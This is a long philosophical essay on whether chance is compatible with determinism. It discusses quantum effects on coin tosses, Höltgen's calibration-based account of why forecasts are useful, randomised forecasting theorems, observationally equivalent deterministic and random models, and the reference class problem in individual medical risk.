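Emily Adlam's *Determinism Beyond Time Evolution* discusses laws that fix a whole history at once. Such laws would also allow indeterminism without chance. For example, a world's first and last states, together with its laws, might fix everything in between, although neither state would do so alone. Partway through that world's history, the past might leave open whether a certain atom will decay. The world would then be indeterministic by Earman's definition, but nothing in it would be random, because the two end states and the laws settle when every atom decays.

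Adlam takes the idea of such laws from physics. In one approach to combining quantum mechanics with gravity, the basic equation describes a quantum state of the universe that never changes. This equation is hard to interpret as a rule for producing each moment from the one before. Adlam suggests that it instead restricts which whole histories are possible, and that with enough restrictions only one history might remain. She does not claim that the fundamental laws will turn out this way.

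### Does quantum chance reach a tossed coin?

Even if a collapse theory is true and radium atoms have chances Lewis would accept, coins may not. Lewis thought coins chancy partly because of air resistance, but in the 1986 postscripts he left open whether such effects were large enough to make the chance of heads one half. Gallow thinks Diaconis's coin-tossing machine decisively shows that they are not. If chance events in the air often changed the result, the machine could not make a coin land the same way every time.

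This is convincing about the coin's flight, but the machine removes the human hand. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, argue that quantum chance enters through the hand. They claim that every successful practical use of probability has a quantum origin. In Physics World's *The quantum coin toss* (2013), the philosopher David Papineau says they are probably right and that the conclusion is not very surprising.

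Albrecht and Phillips begin with colliding balls. Quantum mechanics makes the place where two balls meet slightly uncertain, and each collision magnifies the uncertainty. For billiard balls that travel a metre between collisions, the uncertainty begins at about 5 × 10^-17 metres and grows by a factor of roughly 70 at each collision. After eight collisions it is as large as a ball's radius, so which ball will be hit next is no longer settled. They estimate that this would take about 25 collisions for bumper cars, but less than one for the molecules in air or water. They conclude that all the randomness in air and water is quantum.

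They then connect the motion of water molecules to a coin toss:

1. Random motion in the fluid around nerve cells affects how many tiny channels in the cells are open.
2. This makes the timing of a nerve signal uncertain by about a millisecond.
3. Suppose the hand is moving upwards at 5 metres per second and the flip adds another 5. The uncertain timing of the flip changes the time in the air by about half a millisecond. A similar uncertainty about the catch raises this to about 0.7 milliseconds.
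4. They calculate that this flip makes a coin one centimetre wide spin about 640 times a second. In 0.7 milliseconds it turns nearly half a turn, enough to change the result.

But few people toss coins like this. A coin that left the hand at 10 metres per second would rise about five metres, and 640 turns a second is 32 times the 20 turns a second in the earlier example of Keller's coin. At that slower rate, an uncertainty of 0.7 milliseconds amounts to only 0.014 of a turn. Albrecht and Phillips call their calculation a plausibility argument and admit that they have probably left out important factors. For example, noise in the nerves could affect how hard the thumb strikes the coin. Quantum chance may therefore matter more than the timing alone suggests, but their figures do not show that it decides ordinary tosses.

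The size of the effect matters because a chance that is not exactly 0 or 1 can still be far from one half. If quantum events could change the result of one toss in a million, a coin that was otherwise going to land heads would have a 0.999999 chance of landing heads. That chance is nontrivial, but it doesn't support the claim that heads and tails are equally likely.

The chance of heads is near one half only if the quantum uncertainty spreads over both the starting conditions that lead to heads and those that lead to tails. If the number of turns follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a turn, the chance of heads is within about half a percentage point of 50%, wherever the curve is centred. Quantum mechanics would then supply the initial distribution that the method of arbitrary functions needs. If the standard deviation were 0.014 of a turn, most tosses would have a chance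 of heads very close to 0 or 1.

The chance of heads may also change during the toss. It might be near one half before the nerve signal, but once the coin is on its way to a table and nobody is going to catch it, most of the uncertainty that Albrecht and Phillips describe has been resolved. Someone who then says that the coin still has an even chance of landing heads is wrong by Lewis's standard, even in an indeterministic world.

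Albrecht and Phillips invite counterexamples to their broader claim, and the physicist Sean Carroll suggested bets on the millionth digit of pi, which no quantum event can change. Albrecht and Phillips reply that the randomness comes from how people choose which digit to bet on, which depends on their nerves or on something like a roulette wheel. This may explain why such bets are fair over a long series. But someone who has no idea what the millionth digit is can reasonably be 10% confident that it is a 7, and this 10% is not an objective chance.

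Briggs considers the argument that the world is indeterministic at the quantum level and that this indeterminism carries over to higher levels. If so, Lewis's followers might not need deterministic chance to account for casinos, gases or evolution. Briggs rejects this as an objection to deterministic chance. The argument also doesn't answer Hoefer's complaint that people shouldn't have to wait for physicists to know whether lotteries involve chance. If Bohmian mechanics turned out to be true, Lewis would have to say that everyone who ever entered a lottery had a chance of winning of either 0 or 1, even though every draw would have gone as it did.

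## How can probabilistic predictions be useful whether or not the world is deterministic?

Gamblers and insurers used probabilities long before quantum mechanics, without knowing whether the world is deterministic. Höltgen's explanation of how probabilistic predictions can be useful does not depend on whether determinism is true. It combines an account of where probabilities come from, first proposed in *Practical foundations for probability* (2024), with a proof that predictions can help people make decisions even if there are no objective chances.

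### Prediction methods

Höltgen holds that every probability is the output of a prediction method. Someone using one first describes a situation by only a few of its features. Höltgen calls this description an abstraction. They then apply a predictor, a mathematical function that takes the abstraction and an event and gives a number.

A weather forecaster, for example, measures temperature and air pressure, ignores almost everything else, and feeds the measurements into a computer model. The model might give rain a probability of 30%. Another forecaster who measured in different places or used a different model might get 40% for the same day.

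Probabilities in casinos also depend on an abstraction, though they seem less dependent on anyone's choices. Suppose a casino offers a game with an eight-sided die and a 20-sided die. A player ignores the croupier's name and the surface of the table, and treats both dice as perfectly symmetrical. Each face then has a probability of 1/8 or 1/20, and each pair of faces has a probability of 1/160. To get these numbers, the player has also left out exactly how the croupier throws the dice.

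Höltgen's medical example is the actor Angelina Jolie, whose doctors estimated that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The number presumably came from records of women with the same genetic mutation. If so, the abstraction was "a woman with this mutation" and the predictor was little more than a look-up table. Doctors who used different categories could have given her a different number.

Höltgen thinks all probabilities vary with the description, as Lewis's counterfeit chances do, and that people can choose the method that suits their purpose. This is hard to accept for a radium atom in a collapse theory such as GRW, where even a complete description of the past would leave the probability of decay at one half. But Höltgen's explanation of why predictions are useful doesn't depend on this view, because it works for any numbers that meet a certain condition, wherever they come from.

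### Calibration and total utility

The condition is calibration. Predictions for a finite set of events are calibrated if they add up to the number of those events that occur:

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_d = y₁ + y₂ + … + y_d

Here d is the number of events, p_i is the prediction for event i, and y_i is 1 if that event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. For example, predictions of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 add up to 2, so they are calibrated if exactly two of the three events occur, whichever two they are.

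Many writers use a narrower definition, under which it must rain on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast. Höltgen's definition also applies when all the predictions are different, as they may be if they come from a detailed computer simulation. Unlike Hoefer's argument for following chances, it doesn't require a set-up with a stable frequency.

We can use calibrated predictions to work out how many events will occur, but not which ones. Knowing how many is enough for a gambler who wins the same amount each time. Höltgen extends the argument to cases where the stakes vary. A person's utility is a number that represents how good or bad an outcome is for them. Let u_i(1) be their utility if event i occurs and u_i(0) their utility if it doesn't.

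Höltgen assumes that the predictions are calibrated on sets of equal utility. This means that for each utility value, they are calibrated on the set of events that would bring that value by occurring, and also on the set of events that would bring it by not occurring. The person can then work out their total utility in advance:

1. To find the total, multiply each utility value by the number of times the person receives it, and add up the results.
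2. Take one value, such as −3. The person receives it each time an event that would bring −3 by occurring does occur. By calibration, the number of times this happens equals the sum of the predictions for those events.
3. The person also receives −3 each time an event that would bring it by not occurring fails to occur. The number of times this happens is the size of that set minus the number of its events that occur. By calibration, this equals the sum of 1 − p_i over the set.
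4. The same is true of every other value, so we can replace all the counts with sums of predictions without changing the total.

The result is an exact equation, in which Σ means "add up over all the events":

Σ [y_i u_i(1) + (1 − y_i) u_i(0)] = Σ [p_i u_i(1) + (1 − p_i) u_i(0)]

The left side is the utility the person actually receives, and the right side is the sum of their expected utilities, which they can calculate beforehand. The proof uses only arithmetic and the assumption of calibration, so the result holds even if the past and the laws already fix every outcome.

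So if the predictions are calibrated in this way for each of two policies, the policy with the higher expected total will actually bring the higher total. Philosophers and economists often assume that people should maximise expected utility. Höltgen gives a condition under which doing so gets people what they want, at least if they care about the total. The calibration need not be exact, since small errors in calibration lead to only small errors in the predicted total.

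### When to carry an umbrella

In Höltgen's main example, someone decides each morning whether to take an umbrella. They lose 1 unit of utility if they carry it on a dry day, 3 if they are without it on a wet day, and nothing otherwise. If the forecast probability of rain is p, the expected loss is 1 − p with the umbrella and 3p without it. The two are equal at p = 0.25, so the person should carry the umbrella whenever the forecast is above 25%.

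Suppose that over 100 days the forecast is 10% on 60 days and 50% on the other 40. If it is calibrated at each level, 6 of the 60 days are wet and so are 20 of the 40. The costs of three policies are then:

| Policy | 60 days at 10% | 40 days at 50% | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry above 25% | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| Always carry | 54 | 20 | 74 |
| Never carry | 18 | 60 | 78 |

The person could have calculated all these totals from the forecasts alone. For the policy of carrying when the forecast is above 25%, the total is (60 × 0.1 × 3) + (40 × 0.5 × 1) = 38.

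They could also have foreseen how often each loss would occur. Under this policy, they lose 3 units on 6 days, 1 unit on 20 days, and nothing on the other 74. Someone who cared only about avoiding the worst outcome might prefer to carry the umbrella every day, because they would then never lose more than 1 unit a day.

People with different preferences can use the same forecasts. Someone who loses 19 units rather than 3 when caught in the rain should carry the umbrella whenever the forecast is above 5%, which here means every day. Any policy of carrying the umbrella above a fixed threshold treats all days with the same forecast alike. So if the forecasts are calibrated at each level, anyone whose losses stay the same from day to day can use them to compare all such policies. Höltgen thinks this is why the narrower definition of calibration is so common.

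Calibration also provides a reason to follow the axioms of probability. A set of negative predictions can't be calibrated, because their sum can't equal a number of events. If a forecaster combines the predictions for two outcomes that can't both happen into one prediction that one or the other will happen, calibrated predictions stay calibrated only if the new prediction is the sum of the old ones.

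The usual rule for conditional probabilities has a similar basis. Suppose that on each of 100 days a forecaster gives a 26% probability of rain and a 13% probability of rain with strong wind. If both sets of predictions are calibrated, it rains on 26 days, and 13 of those days have strong wind. The forecaster's probability of strong wind given rain must therefore be 13/26, or one half, to be calibrated on the rainy days.

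### What calibration leaves out

A forecaster who said 26% every day would also be calibrated over these 100 days, since 26 of them are wet. But anyone who followed this forecast would carry an umbrella every day and lose 74 units instead of 38. So useful forecasts must also discriminate, or separate days when rain is common from days when it is rare. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* notes that experienced weather forecasters are on the whole well calibrated, but that anyone who always gives the long-run frequency of rain is too.

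The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, accounts for both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower scores are better. It equals a calibration score plus a refinement score, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast. Both forecasters in the umbrella example have a calibration score of 0. The one who says 10% or 50% has a refinement score of 0.154, and the one who always says 26% has a score of about 0.192.

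Forecasts must also be calibrated on the sets of days that matter to the person using them. Suppose umbrellas are useless in strong wind, so the person leaves theirs at home on windy days. Of the 40 days with a 50% forecast, 20 are windy, and it rains on all of those and on none of the calm days. The forecast is still calibrated over the 40 days, but the person loses 60 units on the windy days and 20 on the calm ones, twice the 30 and 10 they expected.

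Forecasts can't reasonably be expected to be calibrated on every set of days. Over 100 days, there are 2^100 ways to choose when to carry an umbrella, and one is to carry it only on the first day. To calculate the exact loss from that policy in advance, the person needs a forecast for the first day that is calibrated on its own, which means a correct forecast of 0 or 1. The same is true of every other day, so comparing all possible policies would require perfect forecasts. Höltgen's result therefore helps in choosing among a few sensible policies, but not in finding the best possible series of decisions.

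### Why should calibration last?

People have to choose a policy before they know whether the forecasts will be calibrated. Höltgen accepts that they must therefore assume, by induction, that a method that has repeatedly been calibrated on some sets of events will be roughly calibrated on similar sets in future. A theorem about samples gives this assumption some support.

The average calibration error of a collection of predictions is the average prediction minus the share of the predicted events that occur. Among all possible samples of d predictions from a large collection, the share whose average error is lower than the whole collection's by g or more is at most exp(−dg²/2), where exp is the exponential function.

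Suppose a method's average error over the whole collection is 0.2, meaning its predictions are 20 percentage points too high on average. A sample with an average error below 0.05 would make the method look much better than it is. That is at least 0.15 below the true average, so at most about 10.5% of samples of 200 predictions are this misleading. (Höltgen gives the figure as less than 10%, but the formula gives slightly more.) For samples of 500, the limit is about 0.4%. For samples of 40, such as the days with a forecast of 50% in the umbrella example, the limit is 64%, which is too high to offer much reassurance.

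The theorem is about counts of samples, so it too holds in a deterministic world. But the predictions people have already checked are just one sample, and nobody picked it at random from all past and future predictions. To rely on the theorem, we have to assume that this sample is not especially likely to be misleading. A change in the climate, for instance, could make the accuracy of past forecasts a poor guide to the accuracy of later ones. Höltgen recognises that the theorem applies only if there is reason to think the sample unbiased, and doesn't claim to have solved the problem of induction.

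### Forecasts that are calibrated whatever happens

Forecasters who keep correcting their errors can rely less on the future resembling the past. But correction seems not to help if the weather depends on the forecast. Suppose it rains whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. The forecasts will then be badly calibrated whatever the forecaster does.

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can overcome this obstacle by randomising. For example, the forecaster might choose secretly at random between 49% and 51%. If the weather is settled before the forecaster chooses, it can't respond to the choice by bringing rain on all the 49% days and none of the 51% days. With a suitable method of randomising, the forecasts will almost certainly become as close to calibrated as we like in the long run, whatever the weather.

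Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker". If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, even a randomised one, they could achieve calibration by announcing the probability of rain under that strategy each day. John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to finite games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It implies that a player who can randomise can guarantee as good an average result without knowing the opponent's strategy as they could if they knew it. A single forecasting strategy therefore works against every rainmaker. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to guarantee a calibration error of at most 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of at most 0.1.

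The forecaster needs to randomise only because the ordinary test of calibration treats forecasts of 49.9% and 50% as completely different. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) describes a smoother test that gradually combines days with similar forecasts. A forecaster can be sure of passing that test without randomising.

### Betting against a forecaster

Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, test forecasts with a betting game instead of calibration. A sceptic bets against the forecaster, starting with one dollar and never risking debt. Each day the forecaster announces a probability p of rain, and the sceptic chooses a stake M, which can be negative. The sceptic gains M × (1 − p) if it rains and M × (0 − p) if it doesn't. If the sceptic becomes infinitely rich over an endless series of bets, the forecasts have failed.

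A finite version of the game is more practical. Suppose the forecaster always says 50% but it rains on 70 days out of 100. If the sceptic's stake each day is 80% of their money, their money grows by 40% on each wet day and shrinks by 40% on each dry day. After 100 days, an initial dollar becomes about $3,700, which is strong evidence against the forecasts.

On Vovk and Shafer's interpretation, accepting a series of probabilities means expecting that nobody will get rich by betting against them in this game. *Prequential probability* (2009) similarly defines an event as having zero game-theoretic probability if some betting strategy that risks at most one dollar would make the player infinitely rich when the event happens. Neither definition refers to chances. In a deterministic world, Laplace's demon could get rich betting on coin tosses at even odds, but ordinary gamblers have no such strategy.

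Vovk and Shafer prove that a forecaster who randomises can pass any given set of these tests, however the events turn out. The sceptic must first say how they would bet on each possible forecast. One sceptic is enough for the whole set of tests, because they can divide the dollar among several strategies and will get infinitely rich if any one strategy makes infinite gains. As in Hart's proof, the minimax theorem then implies that the forecaster can randomise in a way that keeps the sceptic's average gain close to zero.

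Vovk and Shafer let the forecaster randomise without assuming chance by applying a betting test to the random number generator too. The forecaster starts with a dollar, as the sceptic does, and bets on the generator's numbers. Vovk and Shafer show that the forecaster can keep the sceptic's fortune from ever exceeding the forecaster's by more than a tiny percentage. So if nobody could get rich by betting on the generator, the sceptic won't get rich by betting against the forecasts. A roulette wheel could serve as the generator even in a deterministic world, as long as the events being forecast don't respond to its results.

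If a forecaster can make any series of events look random, then forecasts that pass the tests are no evidence that the events are chancy. Vovk and Shafer suggest that such forecasts may be better called "descriptions of the past rather than predictions of the future". But if a forecaster commits in advance to a probability of one half for every toss of a coin, the results could show that the number is wrong.

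### Is calibration worth having?

Calibration is easy to achieve, which raises doubts about its value. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes a simple forecaster that aims only to get the total number of events right. Applied to rain, it predicts 0 on the first day, then 1 after each wet day and 0 after each dry one. The sum of its predictions never differs from the number of wet days by more than one, so it is almost perfectly calibrated over the whole period, even though it uses no knowledge of the weather beyond the previous day's result.

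Calibration alone may be worth little. Suppose wet and dry days alternate for 100 days, starting with a wet one. Foster and Hart (2023) use weather like this to compare a forecaster who correctly gives a 100% and then a 0% chance of rain in turn with one who always says 50%. Both are calibrated. With the losses from the umbrella example, people who follow the perfect forecasts lose nothing, while people who follow the constant forecast carry an umbrella every day and lose 50 units.

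Perdomo and Recht's simple forecaster also predicts 50 wet days, but it is wrong every day. People who follow it get wet on all the wet days and carry an umbrella on all the dry ones, so they lose 200 units, the most they could lose. Höltgen's result does not apply here because the predictions, though calibrated over all 100 days, are not calibrated over the days when people carry an umbrella or over the days when they don't.

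Perdomo and Recht also doubt the value of calibration at each level of forecast. They think it helps people agree on what forecasts mean, but beyond this "calibration doesn't mean much". If a series of random results contains equal numbers of 1s and 0s, a constant forecast of one half is perfectly calibrated but almost useless for making decisions. They add that no algorithm can guarantee that the future will resemble the past. We can easily calculate how often a basketball player has scored from free throws, but nothing in that record can show that the rate will continue.

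Höltgen replies that if two forecasters discriminate equally well, the calibrated one leads to better decisions. If a forecaster in the original umbrella example said 30% instead of 10% on the 60 mostly dry days, the forecasts would separate the days just as well as before. But anyone who followed them would now carry an umbrella every day, and would expect to lose 62 units but lose 74. With calibrated forecasts, they would have lost 38 units, as expected.

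Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove a general version of this point. They define a person's regret as how much better they could have done, on average, by choosing the best fixed response to each forecast instead of acting as if it were correct. In the example, the regret is 36 units over 100 days, or 0.36 a day. Foster and Hart show that regret is exactly the calibration score when we measure errors by how much utility they lose that person. They also show that a forecasting method is calibrated in the long run if and only if nobody who uses it has regret in the long run, whatever their preferences, as long as their utilities have upper and lower limits.

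Perdomo and Recht therefore underestimate calibration when they treat it mainly as an aid to communication. But they are right that it doesn't show a forecaster knows anything about the future. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart draw a similar conclusion and recommend judging expertise by the Brier score, because forecasters can always make their calibration error tiny. Höltgen also complains that algorithms that only correct past errors often end up predicting the average frequency.

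Forecasters need knowledge of the world to discriminate between days when rain is common and days when it is rare. They have to find features that distinguish these days, such as falling air pressure. No algorithm can guarantee that such features exist or will remain reliable. But falling pressure can be a good sign of rain whether the laws of nature make the rain certain or only probable.

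## Would a forecaster lose anything by leaving the question open?

Höltgen concludes that forecasters need not decide whether the world is deterministic. One reason is that quantum mechanics has deterministic and indeterministic versions, which Höltgen holds no observation can tell apart. This is slightly too strong, because a collapse theory such as GRW predicts tiny departures from standard quantum mechanics that an experiment might detect. But no experiment could distinguish Bohmian mechanics from an indeterministic theory that makes exactly the same predictions.

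Höltgen's other reason is that nobody could find out a coin's quantum chance even if it had one. Anyone trying would need to know the complete wave function and follow an enormous number of quantum events. The chance might be far from one half, but predictions of one half would still be useful.

Lewis could accept this, because he thought people who don't know a chance should average over the chances they consider possible. Suppose one forecaster thinks every toss has a one-half chance of heads. Another thinks the chance of heads is 1 on half the tosses and 0 on the rest, but can't tell which are which. The second forecaster's average is (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.5. They disagree about each toss's chance of heads, but both forecast 50%.

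Höltgen is neutral about determinism but not about objective chance, holding that every probability depends on a description and a model, so there are "no true probabilities to uncover". Lewis would reject this for radium in an indeterministic world. Loewer and Glynn would also reject it for ice cubes and pea plants, because they think the laws of a deterministic world can contain probabilities. Höltgen allows that the disagreement with Lewis would become less clear if one predictor were objectively the best and we were willing to call it true. Lewis's best system is meant to be something like that.

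A more cautious forecaster could leave both questions open. The proof that calibrated predictions are useful makes no assumption about whether objective chances exist.

### How much of the dispute is about words?

Gallow concedes that part of the dispute is verbal and uses separate names for the two kinds of probability. "Tychistic chance" exists only where the fundamental laws are indeterministic, and "deterministic chance" is the kind a coin has in a Newtonian world. Readers who dislike the second name can substitute another, but some disagreement remains. Gallow still disagrees with an incompatibilist who says that the coin's probability reflects only ignorance, and with a compatibilist who says that it has nothing to do with what people know.

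Lyon also finds the debate "merely terminological" in one sense. Incompatibilists use "chance" for the special kind of probability found in indeterministic quantum mechanics, while compatibilists use it for any objective probability that science can discover. Lyon suggests it might be best to drop the word "chance" and ask whether quantum mechanics and statistical mechanics contain the same kind of probability.

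Lyon thinks the probabilities in statistical mechanics aren't chances, for a reason that has little to do with determinism. Statistical mechanics gives probabilities to the microstates that a glass of iced water might be in now. The water is already in one of them, so that microstate is part of the world's history up to the present. If all history is admissible, as Lewis held, someone given the complete history should be certain which microstate is actual, and the others have no chance of being actual. Unlike the derivation from the Principal Principle, this argument doesn't rely on the laws, so it applies in an indeterministic world too. Lyon therefore calls the question of whether chance is compatible with determinism "somewhat of a red-herring".

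Hoefer's objection to the derivation also applies here, since a history that includes the microstate gives us information about it without giving us its chance. Lyon replies that the admissibility of history captures a basic intuition about chance, and that debate can't get much further with someone who lacks that intuition. If Lyon is right, discovering that the world is indeterministic would not make the probabilities of statistical mechanics chances in Lewis's sense.

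Lyon also denies that these probabilities are credences. Schaffer and the philosopher Roman Frigg say that they measure our ignorance of the exact microstate. But suppose the ice has already melted and someone asks why. The usual explanation is that melting was overwhelmingly probable, which leaves a tiny probability that the ice would stay frozen, even though we now know that it melted. By contrast, when people say that an asteroid probably killed the dinosaurs, they give no probability to the dinosaurs' having survived. Explanations of radioactive decay are like the explanation of the melting ice. About half of a sample of uranium-235 decays in 704 million years, and the probability that explains this also allows all of it to decay in that time.

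The argument shows that the probability in the explanation isn't anyone's present degree of belief. It is less effective against Gallow, for whom chances are the credences that would be reasonable before any evidence, so later news about the ice doesn't change them.

Lyon proposes that these probabilities measure how robust an outcome is, meaning how far it would have stayed the same if the details had been different. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gives the example of a square peg that won't go into a round hole. A list of the particles that stopped the peg would explain why it didn't go in, but the shapes also explain why other particles would have stopped it if someone had turned it. For the ice, robustness is a matter of degree, because nearly all, but not all, of the possible microstates lead to melting. Lyon calls the measure of this "counterfactual probability". It requires a way to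 decide what counts as "nearly all", and Lyon only sketches one, based on how similar the possibilities are to each other.

It may not matter to a forecaster which kind of probability this is. Lyon notes that people predict with a distribution that takes account of everything they have observed, and explain with an earlier one that doesn't. Lyon also says that new evidence can remove the uncertainty that goes with other objective probabilities but never the uncertainty that goes with chance, and this difference could matter to a forecaster.

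### Different models, the same observations

Often no amount of data can show whether a process is deterministic. Suppose a process doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step, and subtracts 1 whenever the result is 1 or more. Starting from 0.3, the numbers are 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and so on. An observer sees only whether each number is in the left half of the range (below 0.5) or the right half, so the record begins left, right, left, left, right, right.

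Nolland (2025), in *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts*, uses this rule to show how a deterministic process can produce the same observations as a fair coin:

1. Any starting number from 0.25 up to 0.375 gives a record that begins left, right, left.
2. These numbers make up one eighth of the range. If the starting numbers have a uniform probability distribution, the record has a probability of 1/8, the same as any particular series of three coin tosses.
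3. Numbers in the lower half of this stretch lead to left at the next step, and numbers in the upper half lead to right. So left and right each have a probability of one half, whatever the record has been so far.
4. The same reasoning applies to records of any length.

The match with a coin depends on the uniform distribution, which the rule itself doesn't supply, as in List and Pivato's similar example.

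This kind of match extends beyond one artificial rule. Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, proves that every random process has a deterministic counterpart that gives the same probabilities for what people observe. Werndl calls the general construction "a cheat", because each state of the deterministic system encodes the whole history of the random one. But some matching systems come from ordinary physics. For example, a ball on a billiard table with rounded obstacles can produce a series of results as random as the throws of a die if someone records its position at regular intervals in a suitable way.

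More precise observation doesn't always help to show whether a process is deterministic. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz used a simple deterministic rule as a model of temperature. In the version in Werndl's *Determinism and Indeterminism*, the temperature stays between 0 and 30 degrees, and if it is m today, it will be 4m(1 − m/30) tomorrow. So 10 degrees leads to about 26.7, and 13 degrees to about 29.5. If a thermometer distinguishes only eight ranges, a reading between about 9.3 and 15 degrees is followed by one either between 25.6 and 28.9 or above 28.9, each with a probability of one half. A random model with eight states gives exactly the same probabilities. A thermometer with finer divisions would rule out this model, but a random model with more states would match the new readings too.

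Many Newtonian systems, like random processes, score above zero on a measure of how much new information a process produces. The measure therefore doesn't separate the deterministic models used in science from the random ones, although the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had expected it to. In *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions* (2011), Werndl concludes that scientists can't choose between the two kinds of model by comparing their probability distributions, because the distributions are the same.

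Scientists may still have other reasons to choose. They would have reason to prefer the deterministic model if they could always observe more finely and kept finding new detail, and the random model if they found that there was no further detail. In practice, they usually can't establish either. In *On choosing between deterministic and indeterministic models*, Werndl suggests using indirect evidence. Observations of planets support Galileo's law of falling bodies, although that law doesn't apply to planets, because Newton's mechanics explains both the law and the planets' motion. Similarly, a deterministic model derived from Newton's mechanics gains support from the success of other Newtonian models, while a random model that merely gives the same predictions does not.

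This is a good reason to prefer one model of a billiard ball to another, but a weaker reason to think the world is deterministic, since Newton's mechanics is not the fundamental theory. Nolland recommends believing only in what the matching models share, which is the possible histories and their probabilities, unless new observations distinguish the models. Nolland also leaves open whether those probabilities are chances, credences or something else, and so is more neutral than Höltgen.

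### How far can a forecast improve?

If an outcome has a genuine chance in Lewis's sense, no further facts about the past can improve a forecast that matches that chance, whereas if the past and the laws fix the outcome, there are always further facts that would. For example, if every toss of a coin had a one-half chance of heads, someone predicting from the past could not expect an average Brier score below 0.25. If the past and the laws fixed every toss, a forecaster who knew enough could get a perfect score of 0.

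Roulette is the best-known case of a forecast that turned out to be improvable. In *The Invention of the First Wearable Computer*, Thorp (1998) describes the device that he and Claude Shannon built in 1960 and 1961. One player timed the wheel and one revolution of the ball with a toe-operated switch, and the other heard a musical tone that indicated which eighth of the wheel to bet on.

In tests on a casino wheel in Shannon's house, the device gave an expected gain of about 44%. An American wheel has 38 pockets and pays 35 to 1 on a single number, so a player without the device can expect to lose about 5%. A gain of 44% means winning about once in 25 spins instead of once in 38. Thorp says the device predicted well in Las Vegas, where he and Shannon often bet with ten-cent chips, but the hair-thin wires to the earpiece kept breaking and they never bet seriously. Höltgen goes further and says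 that they used it successfully in casinos.

The device showed that someone who could time the ball could predict the winning pocket with a probability above 1/38. Its predictions were still typically off by about ten pockets, partly because the ball bounced off metal obstacles and the dividers between pockets. The device didn't show that roulette is deterministic, because the same measurements would have helped even if the ball's last few bounces had been chancy.

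The doubling rule is deterministic, but in practice an observer may be able to predict only the next few outcomes. If they know the number to within about a thousandth of the range, they can work out roughly ten entries in the record. To work out 20, they need to know it to within about a millionth, and each further entry requires them to halve the error again.

Whether a forecast can improve depends on what information people can get, and knowing whether determinism is true doesn't settle that. In a Bohmian world each radium atom's decay is determined, but no measurement can improve on the quantum probability. In an indeterministic world, a 30% forecast of rain may still be far from the best possible, because the chance of rain given the complete past might be 90%. A forecaster who learned that the world was indeterministic would still not know which forecasts could be improved.

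A defender of objective chance can reply that physicists need more than a record of failed attempts to improve on the usual probability for radium, since they may not have looked in the right place. If this probability is the chance according to a well-supported theory, they have a reason to stop looking. This is a good argument for paying attention to physical theory, but Bohmian mechanics also gives a reason to stop looking, without using chances that Lewis would accept. In both cases, the reason comes from what the theory implies about measurement.

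### Was the 87% Angelina Jolie's own risk?

In *On individual risk* (2017), the statistician Philip Dawid asked whether Angelina Jolie and her doctors were right to interpret 87% as her own risk of breast cancer. She belonged to many groups besides women with her genetic mutation, and the probability may differ between those groups. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class.

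Alan Hájek distinguishes two versions of the problem. The practical one is which class to use, and the other is whether a single event has one true probability at all. According to Höltgen, Hájek answers that probabilities are always conditional on some description. We can give the probability that John Smith will live to 61 given that he is a 50-year-old Englishman with consumption, but not an unconditional probability that he will live to 61.

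Höltgen points out that even the description doesn't determine the probability, because two mortality tables may give different figures for the same class. Similarly, machine-learning models that use the same data and descriptions and are equally accurate on average can give one person different probabilities. Höltgen therefore replies to Dawid that the 87% was Jolie's own risk, though like every risk it was relative to a method. On this view the reference class problem isn't really a problem, since people can choose whichever method is likely to be calibrated on the cases they care about.

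Determinism would not settle Dawid's question, even if it made Jolie's real risk either 100% or 0. Suppose that 87 of 100 women with a mutation develop cancer. Each may have had a chance of 0.87, or the past and the laws of nature may already have fixed which 87 it would be. The record fits both, because each woman lives only once. Now suppose doctors find a feature that 50 of the women share, and that 49 of those 50 develop cancer but only 38 of the others do. The better figures are then 98% for women with the feature and 76% for the rest. The discovery is useful whether or not the world is deterministic, and it is not evidence either way.

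Computer scientists have studied how far data can settle such individual probabilities. In *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2021), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed that a predictor should pass if no test in a chosen collection can tell real outcomes from ones that a computer generates at random with the predicted probabilities. Whether a predictor passes depends on the tests, and passing doesn't show that its probabilities are chances. For example, if the doubling rule's starting number came from a uniform distribution, a prediction of one half at every step would pass any test that used only the left-right record.

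Aaron Roth and colleagues showed in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2023) that two people who accept the same data can't go on disagreeing much about many cases. Suppose one model gives 1,000 patients an average risk of 70% and another gives them 50%. If 600 fall ill, both models are wrong by ten percentage points on average, and the two people can correct them. Any other number would also count against at least one model. If they repeat this for other groups on which the models differ, they reach nearly the same probabilities for nearly everyone.

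This weakens the worry that individual probabilities are arbitrary, at least where there is enough data to check the groups in question. But two models that gave 87% to all 100 women would agree perfectly even if the past had fixed every case, so agreement doesn't show that the probabilities are true. Höltgen goes further and says there is no ideal algorithm because there are no true probabilities for it to find. That doesn't follow from these results, which are compatible with true chances that nobody can identify.

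A defender of chance can also object that Jolie had to decide what to do about her own body, and calibration over many women gave her no guarantee about herself. Höltgen accepts that it would be too much to expect calibration over a few very serious decisions, and suggests that people may reasonably be more cautious in such cases. Höltgen adds that good calibration in the past gives at least a small reason to trust a single prediction. If that reason comes from the theorem about samples, it is very small, because with only one prediction the theorem allows nearly 99% of samples to be as misleading as those in the earlier example. Peirce thought that someone facing a single risky choice could be logical only by caring about the whole community and not just about their own fate, which would be hard for a patient to do.

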